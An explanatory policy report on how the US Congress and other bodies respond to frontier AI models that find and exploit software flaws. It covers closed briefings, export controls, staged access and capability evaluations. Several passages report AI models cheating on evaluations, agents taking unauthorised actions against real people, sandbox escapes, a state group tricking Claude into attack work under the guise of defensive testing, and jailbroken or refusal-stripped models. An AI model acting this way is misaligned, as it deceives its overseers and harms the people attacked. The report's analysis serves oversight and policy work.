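# How Legislatures Respond to AI Models That Can Carry Out Cyberattacks: Closed Briefings, Disclosure Duties and Limits on Access

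## What is a dual-use AI cyber capability, and what can a legislature do about it?

A dual-use AI cyber capability is an AI model's ability to find or exploit software flaws, which serves both defence and attack. On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to offer to the general public. The model could find serious flaws in widely used software and write working attacks on them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that it had already found thousands of severe flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The people who maintain that software could use the model to repair it, but criminals or hostile states could use it to break in. Legislatures have been working out how to respond since that spring.

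The US Treasury Secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an urgent meeting in the week of the launch, according to Reuters' *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks, sources say* (2026). Later in April, Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI each briefed staff of a House committee in private, as a committee aide confirmed in Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models*. By 13 May, 35 House members from both parties had written to the White House's National Cyber Director, giving the director 30 days to brief their staff (Office of Rep. Latta, 2026). They also asked for a standing arrangement for briefing Congress whenever a new AI capability affects national security.

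### One flaw, two readers

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system's owner did not allow. An exploit is code, or a sequence of steps, that uses the flaw. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw, and it protects only the machines it is installed on.

In an invented example, ten hospitals use the same program for booking appointments. A patient logs in and opens a booking at a web address ending in 4071. The program checks that the user has logged in, but its programmer forgot to make it check that the booking belongs to that user. The missing check is the vulnerability. Anyone with an account can type 4072 instead and read a stranger's booking. The exploit is a short script that counts upward through the booking numbers and saves every page. The patch is one added line that compares the booking's owner with the logged-in user.

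An AI model that analyzes this program's code will give every user the same finding, that the page never checks ownership. The software's maker and a thief both need that finding, one to write the patch and the other to write the script. A developer can train a model to explain the flaw and refuse to write the script, but here it takes very little work to get from the explanation to the script. The script also has honest uses. Maintainers receive many false alarms, and a working exploit proves that a flaw is real.

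The outcome in this example depends mostly on who learns of the flaw first. If the maker does, it can write the patch on Monday, the hospitals can install it by Friday, and a thief who notices the flaw a week later gets nothing. If the thief learns first, the records are gone before the maker knows anything needs fixing. Security specialists use the term "zero-day vulnerability" for a flaw that the software's developers do not yet know about.

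A patch can also reveal the flaw it fixes. Once the maker publishes it, anyone can compare the new version with the old one and work out the flaw from what changed. A hospital that takes a month to install the patch is exposed for that month. This is a concern with current models. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's model turning flaws that were known but not yet widely patched into exploits.

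So finding flaws faster helps defenders only if they can also get the fixes written and installed. Attackers don't have to wait for either step. When Anthropic made its announcement, maintainers had yet to patch more than 99 percent of the vulnerabilities that its researchers had found with the model. Carlini and colleagues attribute this partly to their own caution, because human reviewers check the most severe findings before anyone sends them to a maintainer. The team then keeps the details private until a fix exists, or for at most 135 days after the report. Installing fixes also takes time. A security executive pointed out in Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) that updating the equipment on a cargo ship or a cell tower is harder than running a software update.

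Software flaws were a serious threat before AI models could carry out cyberattacks. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* recounts how the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks of 2017 exploited such flaws, and how in 2021 a single flaw in Log4j, a component used in many other programs, put millions of systems at risk. Finding these flaws used to take a long time and few people had the expertise to do it, which gave everyone some protection.

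An attacker has to find a weakness and then build an attack that uses it, and Epoch AI, a research group, treats these as separate abilities. Anthropic was more worried about the second. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives Claude Mythos Preview's skill at turning vulnerabilities into complete attacks as a primary reason for its restricted release. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, also found a step up over earlier models, so Anthropic's judgement has some outside support.

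### Why the model is hard to regulate as a weapon

Mythos Preview is a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws often define such models by the amount of computing used to train them. Carlini and colleagues write that the model's cyber skills emerged from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, and that the same improvements made it better at patching. Anthropic did not set out to build a hacking tool, so a law aimed at "AI for hacking" would miss a model like this, which was built for office work and programming. But a law that covers the skill itself will also cover general-purpose products with millions of ordinary users.

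Control over a model depends on who holds its weights, the numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it, including by removing its refusals. Anthropic keeps the weights of its Claude models on servers it controls and lets customers send requests to them, so it can refuse a customer or shut down the service. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, permanently gives up that option. Theft of the weights has much the same effect. Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without its weights by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them, which is called distillation. In April 2026, the White House accused Chinese entities of doing this on an industrial scale.

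### What Congress can do, and what it cannot

The US Constitution does not mention congressional investigations. The Supreme Court has held that the power to investigate follows from the power to legislate, and both chambers have delegated it to their committees, according to *Congressional Oversight and Investigations* (2024), a guide by the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service. An inquiry must fall within the committee's jurisdiction and serve a valid legislative purpose, but these limits are broad.

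The best-known tool is the hearing, where witnesses answer questions on the record and usually in public. In a closed briefing, officials or company staff inform lawmakers or their aides with no public or press present. Such a briefing is classified only if it contains government secrets and everyone in the room is cleared to hear them.

A committee can also subpoena documents and testimony. Almost every House committee lets its chair issue a subpoena alone, while most Senate committees require the chair to get agreement from the senior member of the other party. If the recipient refuses, Congress can seek a criminal prosecution for contempt or ask a federal court to declare that the recipient must comply. Recipients keep their constitutional rights, and a president can resist some demands by claiming executive privilege, the confidentiality of presidential decision-making.

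Members who do not chair a committee can only request information from companies. In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, led dozens of members in demanding information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security failures at both companies. Each company sent some of it. Casar's office wrote in *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) that neither had met the members' standard of openness. That is one side's view of the dispute, but the members could not compel a fuller answer.

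Democrats will take control of Congress after the current session, CyberScoop reports, which will give them the committee chairs and the power to issue subpoenas. House Democrats have already signalled that they will investigate AI companies and push for new rules (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Republicans complain that the government is not enforcing existing laws.

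A legislature can also influence agencies less visibly, through their budgets. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) counts the yearly spending process among the most effective forms of oversight, since committees can examine an agency's work in detail and then raise or cut its budget. Agency resources are a current concern in AI and cybersecurity. CISA, the agency that coordinates civilian cyber defence, has lost about a third of its staff, and five House Democrats have asked GAO, Congress's auditor, to find out what the country lost as a result, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House Democrats ask GAO to review CISA workforce cuts* (2026).

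Finally, Congress can pass a law that requires a company to do something it never agreed to, or that gives an agency a new power. This takes a majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto, which is why letters and briefings come first.

### The president and the companies

A president can act faster than a legislature, but an executive order can do less than a law. On 2 June 2026 Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which required federal agencies to set up a process for examining "covered frontier models", defined as models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold. Participation is voluntary for companies. A developer that takes part gives the government access to a model 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order provided no new money, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced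 Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. Orders are also easy to undo. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, he cancelled an October 2023 order that included some similar tasks.

The president's officials can act much more forcefully under a power that Congress has already delegated. Ten days after the voluntary order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two newer Anthropic models, then lifted them on 30 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Congress learned the reasons afterwards, if at all. Four House members wrote to the department within the week asking for its legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026). In August, a group of senators argued in the Office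 of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that a predictable process for evaluating such models needs a statute.

The most obvious argument for legislation is that a company decides only about its own product and can change its mind. In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to users it selected, and by October it had moved them into a new programme with three levels of access. Another developer with an equally capable model could choose differently. The main difficulty is that legislatures are slow. Anthropic made its choice within weeks of seeing what the model could do, and few legislatures could have passed anything in that time.

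### The American bodies involved

The House Homeland Security Committee, which has received most of the reported briefings, oversees the Department of Homeland Security. The House and Senate intelligence committees supervise the spy agencies and routinely handle secrets.

One of those agencies is the National Security Agency (NSA), the part of the Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications and also protects the government's most sensitive networks. It can therefore use a dual-use finding for both spying and defense. The government already has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to tell a software maker about a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. In May, the 35 House members asked whether this process could cope with a large number of flaws found by AI.

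The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, leads the national effort to reduce risk to cyber and physical infrastructure, according to a letter to the department from Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. CISA can issue binding instructions to civilian federal agencies, but it mostly advises hospitals and water companies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, evaluates what AI models can do. According to Government Executive's *House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, the NSA had access to Mythos in May 2026 while CISA reportedly lacked full access, so the agency responsible for helping civilian defenders had less access than the one that also conducts espionage.

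### Four tools

Staged access means releasing a model to selected users first, then to more users in steps. In the hospital example, the maker of the booking program would get the model some weeks before the public and use that time to find and patch the program's flaw. Anthropic began with roughly 50 organisations and announced about 150 more in June (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A company can stage access on its own, but a legislature could require it or set rules for who qualifies. Staged access stops helping once a comparable model is freely available, and a software maker without early access benefits only if someone who has it finds the maker's flaw and reports it.

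A reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a public authority about a capability, a risk or an incident. The developer would have to disclose that its model finds flaws like the one in the booking program, or that somebody has stolen the weights, but it could still release the model. The effect then depends on the agency that receives the report, which may do little with even a good one if it is short of staff.

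In pre-release testing, a government or an outside body examines the model before the developer offers it to users. Testers might give it programs with known flaws and count how many flaws it finds and how many it can exploit. Someone has to decide what count is too high, and under the June order that threshold is secret. The Congressional Research Service says a voluntary scheme could leave gaps if large developers decline to join, officials define the covered models too narrowly, or the review is too short to reveal the danger. It leaves Congress to consider whether to make testing compulsory.

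A release control is a government power to delay, limit, suspend or forbid a model's release or use. It is the only one of these tools that can stop a developer who wants to go ahead, but it can also do the most damage if officials make a mistake. The Commerce Department's June restriction covered access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by switching both models off for every customer, including the defenders who were using one of them to find flaws. Anthropic could do this because it had not published the models' weights. If it had, an order to withdraw the models would not have stopped the copies people had already downloaded.

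## What can current models do, and how good is the evidence?

Current AI models can find unknown flaws in real software, write working exploits for some of them, and take over small, poorly defended test networks without human help. There is much less evidence about how models would do against a well-defended organisation. Legislatures need to know which abilities have been demonstrated and which have not, because a law that restricts models has to define the level of capability at which the restrictions apply.

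Finding a flaw and writing an exploit are only the first steps towards causing damage. The exploit also has to work on the target's real machines, with their protections switched on. The first machine the attacker gets into rarely holds anything valuable, so the attacker then has to reach others without setting off alarms. An attacker using the hospital's booking flaw could skip most of this, because a short script could copy the records directly. Attacks through serious flaws in browsers and operating systems usually take more work. Most tests of AI models cover only some of these steps, and the testers supply the rest.

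### Hacking puzzles

The simplest tests are "capture the flag" challenges, which come from competitions for human hackers. The tester hides a short piece of text, the flag, in a small system with a deliberate weakness. The model gets access to the system, which nobody is defending, and succeeds if it finds the flag.

CyBench is a public collection of 40 such challenges from four competitions. Anthropic ran 35 of them on Claude Mythos Preview, leaving out five because of technical constraints, and the model solved all 35 at the first attempt. These results come from *Section 3*, an online summary of the cyber chapter in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests and risks. Meserole therefore slightly overstated the result when he told a House subcommittee that the model was the first to complete every CyBench task (*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*,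 2026). Because the model solved every challenge it was given, CyBench can no longer be used to distinguish it from stronger models.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets its own, harder puzzles. No model could complete its expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored 71.4 percent on expert tasks against 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The gap of about three points is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better, because AISI's figure for Mythos Preview fell by more than four points between the two publications.

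AISI also estimates the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends by a wide margin. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. It did so even though AISI capped the amount of text the models could process, which lowers scores. But six tasks are a small sample, and the human times for most tasks in the suite are experts' estimates.

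Meserole told Congress that none of this was a sudden jump. In early 2025 researchers had predicted that the best score on a software engineering test would reach 87 percent a year later. The leading models at the start of 2026 scored around 80 percent, and Mythos Preview scored 93. Meserole also pointed to earlier discoveries, including about 20 unknown flaws that Google's Big Sleep system found in 2025. Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, which the developers fund. Its members, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have an interest in how alarmed Congress is. The argument is reasonable for general programming skill, but AISI measured cyber skills directly and found that they were improving faster than the earlier trend. AISI could not tell whether the faster pace would last.

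Puzzle scores can overstate a model's hacking skill, for instance because the model may have read about a published flaw during training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100 percent on a benchmark but 39 percent after testers rebuilt the benchmark without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The second score is still high for unfamiliar flaws, but a lawmaker who saw only the first would overestimate the model's skill.

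Models also cheat in evaluations. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked sometimes tried a prohibited shortcut, such as searching the internet for the solution. AISI staff read the transcripts by hand to keep successful cheating out of the published scores, but they warn that this may work less well as models improve. In one later test, AISI found that agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

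### Flaws in real software

Some tests come closer to a real attack by using software that people run. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Testers give the model a vulnerability to turn into an exploit, so the test doesn't measure whether the model can find one itself. A model gets the top mark if it makes the browser component run code of the attacker's choosing. The strongest models did this for an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so an ordinary customer would have got less help.

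The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI on a test that also required GPT-6 Astra to find flaws itself. The test had 226 challenges using current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge set a security goal that the testers could verify, but they planted no flaws and gave the model no route to the goal. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

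| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that experts are not very good at predicting which tasks will be difficult for a model. That would make it harder to write a capability threshold in advance.

The flaws Astra found also differ a lot in how much damage they could do, which a count of "zero-day vulnerabilities found" would not show. In a widely used database program, it found a flaw and wrote an exploit that would let an attacker with network access run commands on the server and read its data. In a common browser, its exploit worked only because Irregular had turned off the sandbox, which keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer. A real attacker would have needed a second flaw to get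 past the sandbox. On an up-to-date phone, Astra found that an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them.

OpenAI calls its threshold for the most dangerous cyber capability Critical. A model meets it if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened (strongly protected) critical systems and develop working exploits for them. A model also meets it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded from automated tests and expert assessments that Astra meets this threshold. In its public summary, OpenAI adds the condition that the model has "the right tools and access".

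OpenAI's rating is hard to reconcile with Irregular's finding of no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI had other tests to draw on, and the two companies may not mean the same thing by "hardened", so a statute that used the word would have to define it. The rating brought extra safeguards and restrictions, which gave OpenAI a reason not to exaggerate, although an alarming rating also advertises a powerful model.

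### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a practice network that experts build for simulated attacks. AISI's main one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from looking around the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish it. The testers tell the model to attack and give it initial access to the network, so it does not have to break in from outside.

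In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, "The Last Ones", in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI reports that by May a later version of Mythos Preview had completed the range in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The later version also became the first model to complete "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. By July four closed-weight models had completed "The Last Ones", the best of them in seven of ten attempts.

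Mythos Preview's success rate doubled without a change of name, so a test before release may not describe the version that customers use a few months later. Results also depend on the computing budget. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that they got further as the budget grew, with no sign of levelling off. AISI stops each attempt at 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process), which cost about $85 with Opus 4.6. A government or a criminal group could afford far more, so a model that fails within AISI's limit might succeed with a larger budget.

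The range is easier to attack than a real company's network in other ways. It has no security staff or defensive software, and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. The designers also made sure that there was a route through the network. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had given it access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against good defences.

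In September, the consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models against a defended network. It gave each model an attacking computer without special hacking software and scored the attacks from network logs and intrusion sensors, not the models' own accounts. Half of the score came from a separate test of how well the models found software flaws. Claude Mythos scored 80, xAI's Grok-4.5 scored 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*. With a stolen employee login, Mythos took administrator control on every attempt. It was also the only model to break in without a login. Booz Allen did not test GPT-6 Astra.

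This is stronger evidence than the AISI ranges provide that a model can get past some defences. But Booz Allen published the index alongside a product for stopping AI attacks, so it benefits if readers are worried. The index's results on finding flaws are also confusing. Every model did well on a planted flaw. The firm wrote that all nine frontier models scored zero on a real, unseen flaw in a large software library, but also that Mythos had understood the flaw well enough to exploit it. The Next Web noticed the contradiction and suggests that the zero applies to the scoring, not to every attempt.

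Booz Allen's most useful finding for lawmakers may be that a weak model, Claude Sonnet 5, rivalled Mythos when the firm connected it to a harness, which is software that gives a model hacking tools and keeps it on task. Sonnet 5 scored only 13 by itself, so a law that classifies models by their scores without a harness could fail to cover it.

### What developers report

Developers can test models before anyone else sees them, and they publish the results in system cards. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at tasks such as writing exploits, but only modestly better than Mythos Preview. In September it reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. By the company's own account, then, the large improvement came with Mythos Preview in April, and the next two models added less. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.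 It is better at finding flaws and less likely to leave its test environment in controlled trials, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026).

One model can have two very different scores in these cards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company sells the same underlying model as Claude Mythos to approved organisations and as Claude Fable to everyone. Fable has additional safeguards, including, in the June version, separate software that detected cyber requests and passed them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Fable 5 therefore scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. Fable's score shows what the public can do with the service, but Mythos's score is a better guide to what a thief could do with the weights, since the thief would not have to run the detection software.

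A developer also chooses which tests to run and which results to publish. Outside tests reduce the problem of selective reporting, but testers depend on developers for access. Irregular needed OpenAI's cooperation to test Astra in depth, and AISI was given the later version of Mythos Preview.

### Attacks in the world

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude's coding tool against about 30 organisations around the world. The group tricked the model into treating the work as defensive testing for legitimate companies. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies such risks, testified about the campaign in December at a joint hearing of two House subcommittees. He said the campaign suggested that AI agents could automate 80 to 90 percent of the human tasks in an effective attack, according to LaCasse in *US House subcommittees explore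 cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

Anthropic's automated systems detected the activity, but the group had hidden its location and partly evaded them. Graham told the subcommittees that the company would have flagged the users earlier if it had known they were in China. The group had also invested heavily in its own network infrastructure. This was a capable organisation using AI to work faster and on a larger scale, so the case is weak evidence about what a beginner could do.

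The campaign still matters because it happened months before Mythos Preview, with weaker models. It shows that people can use AI for much of the labour in a real operation, even with a model that could not finish AISI's practice network alone. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which could observe the group's use of Claude directly but also had a reputation to protect. The figure of 30 counts targets, not successful break-ins.

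According to Meserole, groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used AI at many stages of their operations, and relatively unskilled criminals have sold ransomware that AI wrote for them. Royal Hansen, a Google vice president, told the December hearing that attackers had begun deploying malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while it runs, though he called this "still nascent".

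In November 2026 the European Commission confirmed that an AI-assisted attack had disrupted its services. The Commission took certain services offline to contain the incident and had no evidence of a data breach, according to *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services* (Arghire, 2026). Its own precautions therefore caused at least part of the disruption. "AI-assisted" could mean that a model ran most of the operation or that somebody used a chatbot to write one email, so the confirmation is better evidence that attackers use AI against major institutions than of what the AI contributed.

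Ten days earlier, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had warned more broadly that AI was industrialising cyberattacks and leaving less time before attackers exploit a flaw, according to Euronews' *AI is industrialising cyberattacks and shrinking the time for exploitation* (2026).

Real attacks are the only direct evidence of damage, but they are a poor measure of capability. A victim can usually see what an intruder did but not whether a person or a model chose each step. A developer can see misuse on its own servers, but not when an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer.

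### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. For models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months. AISI measures the gap by finding an earlier closed model with similar results and counting the months between the two releases. The Chinese model GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On longer simulated attacks, it was closer to Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

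AISI puts less weight on the longer gap because it has only a few ranges to test on. It also thinks its results slightly underestimate open models, because it did not tune the set-up to get the most out of them. Safeguards made little difference to the results. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals easily. An attempt at "The Last Ones" cost an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far, but an attacker could afford many more attempts with it.

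Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, narrowed the gap on one test, "The Last Ones". Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights later that month. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 averaged 17 steps on the test and completed it once in ten attempts. Its average was close to that of Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, but the strongest American models averaged 28.5 steps. K3 was much further behind at writing exploits and did not reach the top mark on any of ExploitBench's 41 vulnerabilities. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The testers called their assessment preliminary.

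If the lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have been due between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that its estimate cannot predict this, because open models had never before needed to match a jump as large as April's. Booz Allen expects most of the 18 models it tested to reach Mythos's level within six months of its September index. It has not tested open-weight models with a good harness, but suspects some such pairings are already fully capable.

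## What happened in the closed briefings to Congress?

AI companies briefed congressional staff behind closed doors in April 2026, and in May Anthropic gave members of the House Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration of Claude Mythos Preview. Closed meetings leave no public transcript, so the public knows about them only from press reports, the committee's statements and attendees. Some of these accounts conflict. The table lists the main reported meetings and the open hearings from the same period.

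| Date | Who presented | Audience | Status | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2025 | Anthropic, Google and two smaller firms | Two House subcommittees | Open | Public hearing |
| 22 April 2026 | NCITE, a government-backed research centre | House members and staff | Closed | Members spoke to reporters afterwards |
| 23 April 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, separately | House Homeland Security staff | Closed; classified, according to one aide | The aide told Axios |
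| By 13 May 2026 | Director of the NSA | Senators Warner and Cotton | Not disclosed | Warner told Politico |
| 13 May 2026 | Anthropic | House Homeland Security members | Closed | The Hill, then people who attended |
| 4 June 2026 | Google, an industry body, a start-up and a civil liberties group | House cybersecurity subcommittee | Open | Public hearing |
| Late July 2026 (planned) | Heads of OpenAI and Nvidia | Senator Warner | Private | Warner's spokesperson confirmed it |
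| September 2026 (planned) | Three independent experts | Senators | Private | Press report |
| 2 December 2026 | Technology and security experts | House Oversight Committee | Open | Public hearing |

OpenAI told Axios that it had also briefed several House and Senate committees in the week of 23 April, but Axios named only one. Anthropic described its session that week as part of its regular contact with congressional staff. In February, before Mythos, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was due to discuss AI policy with Republican senators behind closed doors, according to *Anthropic CEO Meeting Senate Banking GOP on Tuesday* (Rabello, 2026).

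### The open hearing of December 2025

Congress first took up the subject in public, after Anthropic disclosed a Chinese state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude. On 26 November 2025 Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, and two subcommittee chairs asked Anthropic, Google and the encryption company Quantum Xchange to testify. They cited Anthropic's findings as the reason (House Homeland Security Committee, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025). In its letter to Anthropic, the committee (2025) emphasised that the attackers had used Claude to coordinate and carry out the intrusion, not just to draft text or suggest tactics.

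At the hearing on 17 December, Anthropic's Logan Graham asked Congress to arrange rapid testing of models for abilities that affect national security. Graham also wanted a programme for developers to share threat intelligence with government agencies, and AI tools for defenders that matched what attackers had. Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, asked who would catch the next attack if AI replaced the people who catch attacks now. Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, wanted to extend a law, due to expire at the end of January, that protects companies from liability when they report cyberattacks to the government.

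Andy Ogles, the Tennessee Republican who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, suggested a bipartisan working group to draft proposals. But LaCasse reported that nobody proposed concrete legislation that day.

### Jailbroken models and staff briefings in April

In April, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos, House members from both parties met quietly with people from industry to discuss AI, and many of them voiced concern about the new model, according to a press account that Rep. Min's office republished. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, sounded more positive and compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek*. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, doubted that Congress would put sensible guardrails in place.

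On 22 April the House Homeland Security Committee hosted a closed demonstration for all House members. Presenters from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a Department of Homeland Security research centre, showed "jailbroken" models, which are models with their safeguards bypassed or removed. Members could question the models themselves, but the presenters concealed their names.

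NCITE distinguishes "censored" models, which include Claude and ChatGPT, from "abliterated" ones, in which somebody has disabled the mechanism that refuses requests. Its researchers had asked one of each to plan an attack on that summer's America 250 celebration in Washington. The censored model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. Garbarino told reporters afterwards that he had asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. These details come from the House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026), which reprints Politico's report of the session.

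Several Republicans left the briefing alarmed. August Pfluger of Texas called the models "very scary" and wanted guardrails on them. Ogles found it frightening that most of the tools were available off the shelf, and said Congress was "light years behind". Committee members told Axios that the session had made regulating AI feel more urgent to them.

The session was mostly about terrorism, though, so it was weak evidence of how well models can hack. It also showed a different problem from the one Mythos posed in April, because a rule about who may use Mythos would not stop someone from using an abliterated model already on their computer.

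The next day, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the committee's staff in separate sessions. OpenAI was releasing its own hacking model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, in tiers at the time. A committee aide told Axios that the briefings covered the new models and what they meant for the security of critical infrastructure such as power and water. They also touched on the White House's accusation of copying by China. Axios does not mention a live demonstration.

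### Were the April briefings classified?

The aide told Axios that both staff briefings were classified. Three weeks later, CyberScoop's *Closed briefing sets stage for House hearing on Anthropic’s Mythos* reported that the committee's Democrats were requesting a classified briefing with Anthropic, and referred to the April session only as "closed". The request seems odd if Anthropic had already given a classified briefing.

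Both reports could be accurate. The April sessions were for staff, so the Democrats may have wanted a classified briefing for members. Or the aide may have used "classified" loosely, to mean private. A company's test results aren't classified just because the company keeps them confidential. OpenAI and Anthropic were both working with federal agencies by then, though, so they could have had classified information to discuss.

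Classified briefings usually come from government officials. In July 2023, for example, Pentagon, intelligence and White House officials gave one on AI to about 70 senators, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A ‘Candid, Wake Up Call,’ Schumer Says*. The April briefings were closed and may also have been classified. The aide's willingness to list their topics doesn't rule this out, because the subject of a classified briefing need not be secret.

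### The Mythos demonstration of 13 May

Anthropic started with the executive branch, briefing the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May on how to defend their systems against attackers with models like Mythos, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month*. On 13 May, it demonstrated the model live to members of the House Homeland Security Committee. Graham led the session with Josh Tilstra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic. The Hill first reported the session, and attendees then spoke to other outlets, some anonymously.

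This demonstration was apparently unclassified. Members described it to reporters the same day, and the Democrats were still asking for a classified one.

An aide who attended told Government Executive that members saw how the model identifies software vulnerabilities and reasons about them. *New era of cyber threats*, a Politico report by Nickel and Miller (2026), quotes Lou Correa, a California Democrat, as saying that Anthropic had used Mythos to show "how to break into my bank account". The model looked for weaknesses in the code and used one to get in. Garbarino said the company had also shown how to use the model for defence.

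A cyber bill in this committee would depend heavily on four people, the leaders of each party on the full committee and on its cybersecurity subcommittee. Only Garbarino saw the demonstration. Bennie Thompson of Mississippi, the committee's top Democrat, missed it, as did Ogles and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, who lead the subcommittee for their parties. Ogles had a scheduling conflict and Ramirez had prior commitments, although her office expected a rundown from staff.

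### What lawmakers asked about

Members of both parties wanted to preserve the US lead in AI. One attendee told CyberScoop that this "basically came down to preserving our edge on compute power", the supply of chips and data centres that developers need to train and run models. Members also discussed how to keep advanced chips out of China. Garbarino asked when China would catch up, and said it could be only six to 12 months behind. Two months later, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated a similar lag for the best open-weight models, several of them Chinese.

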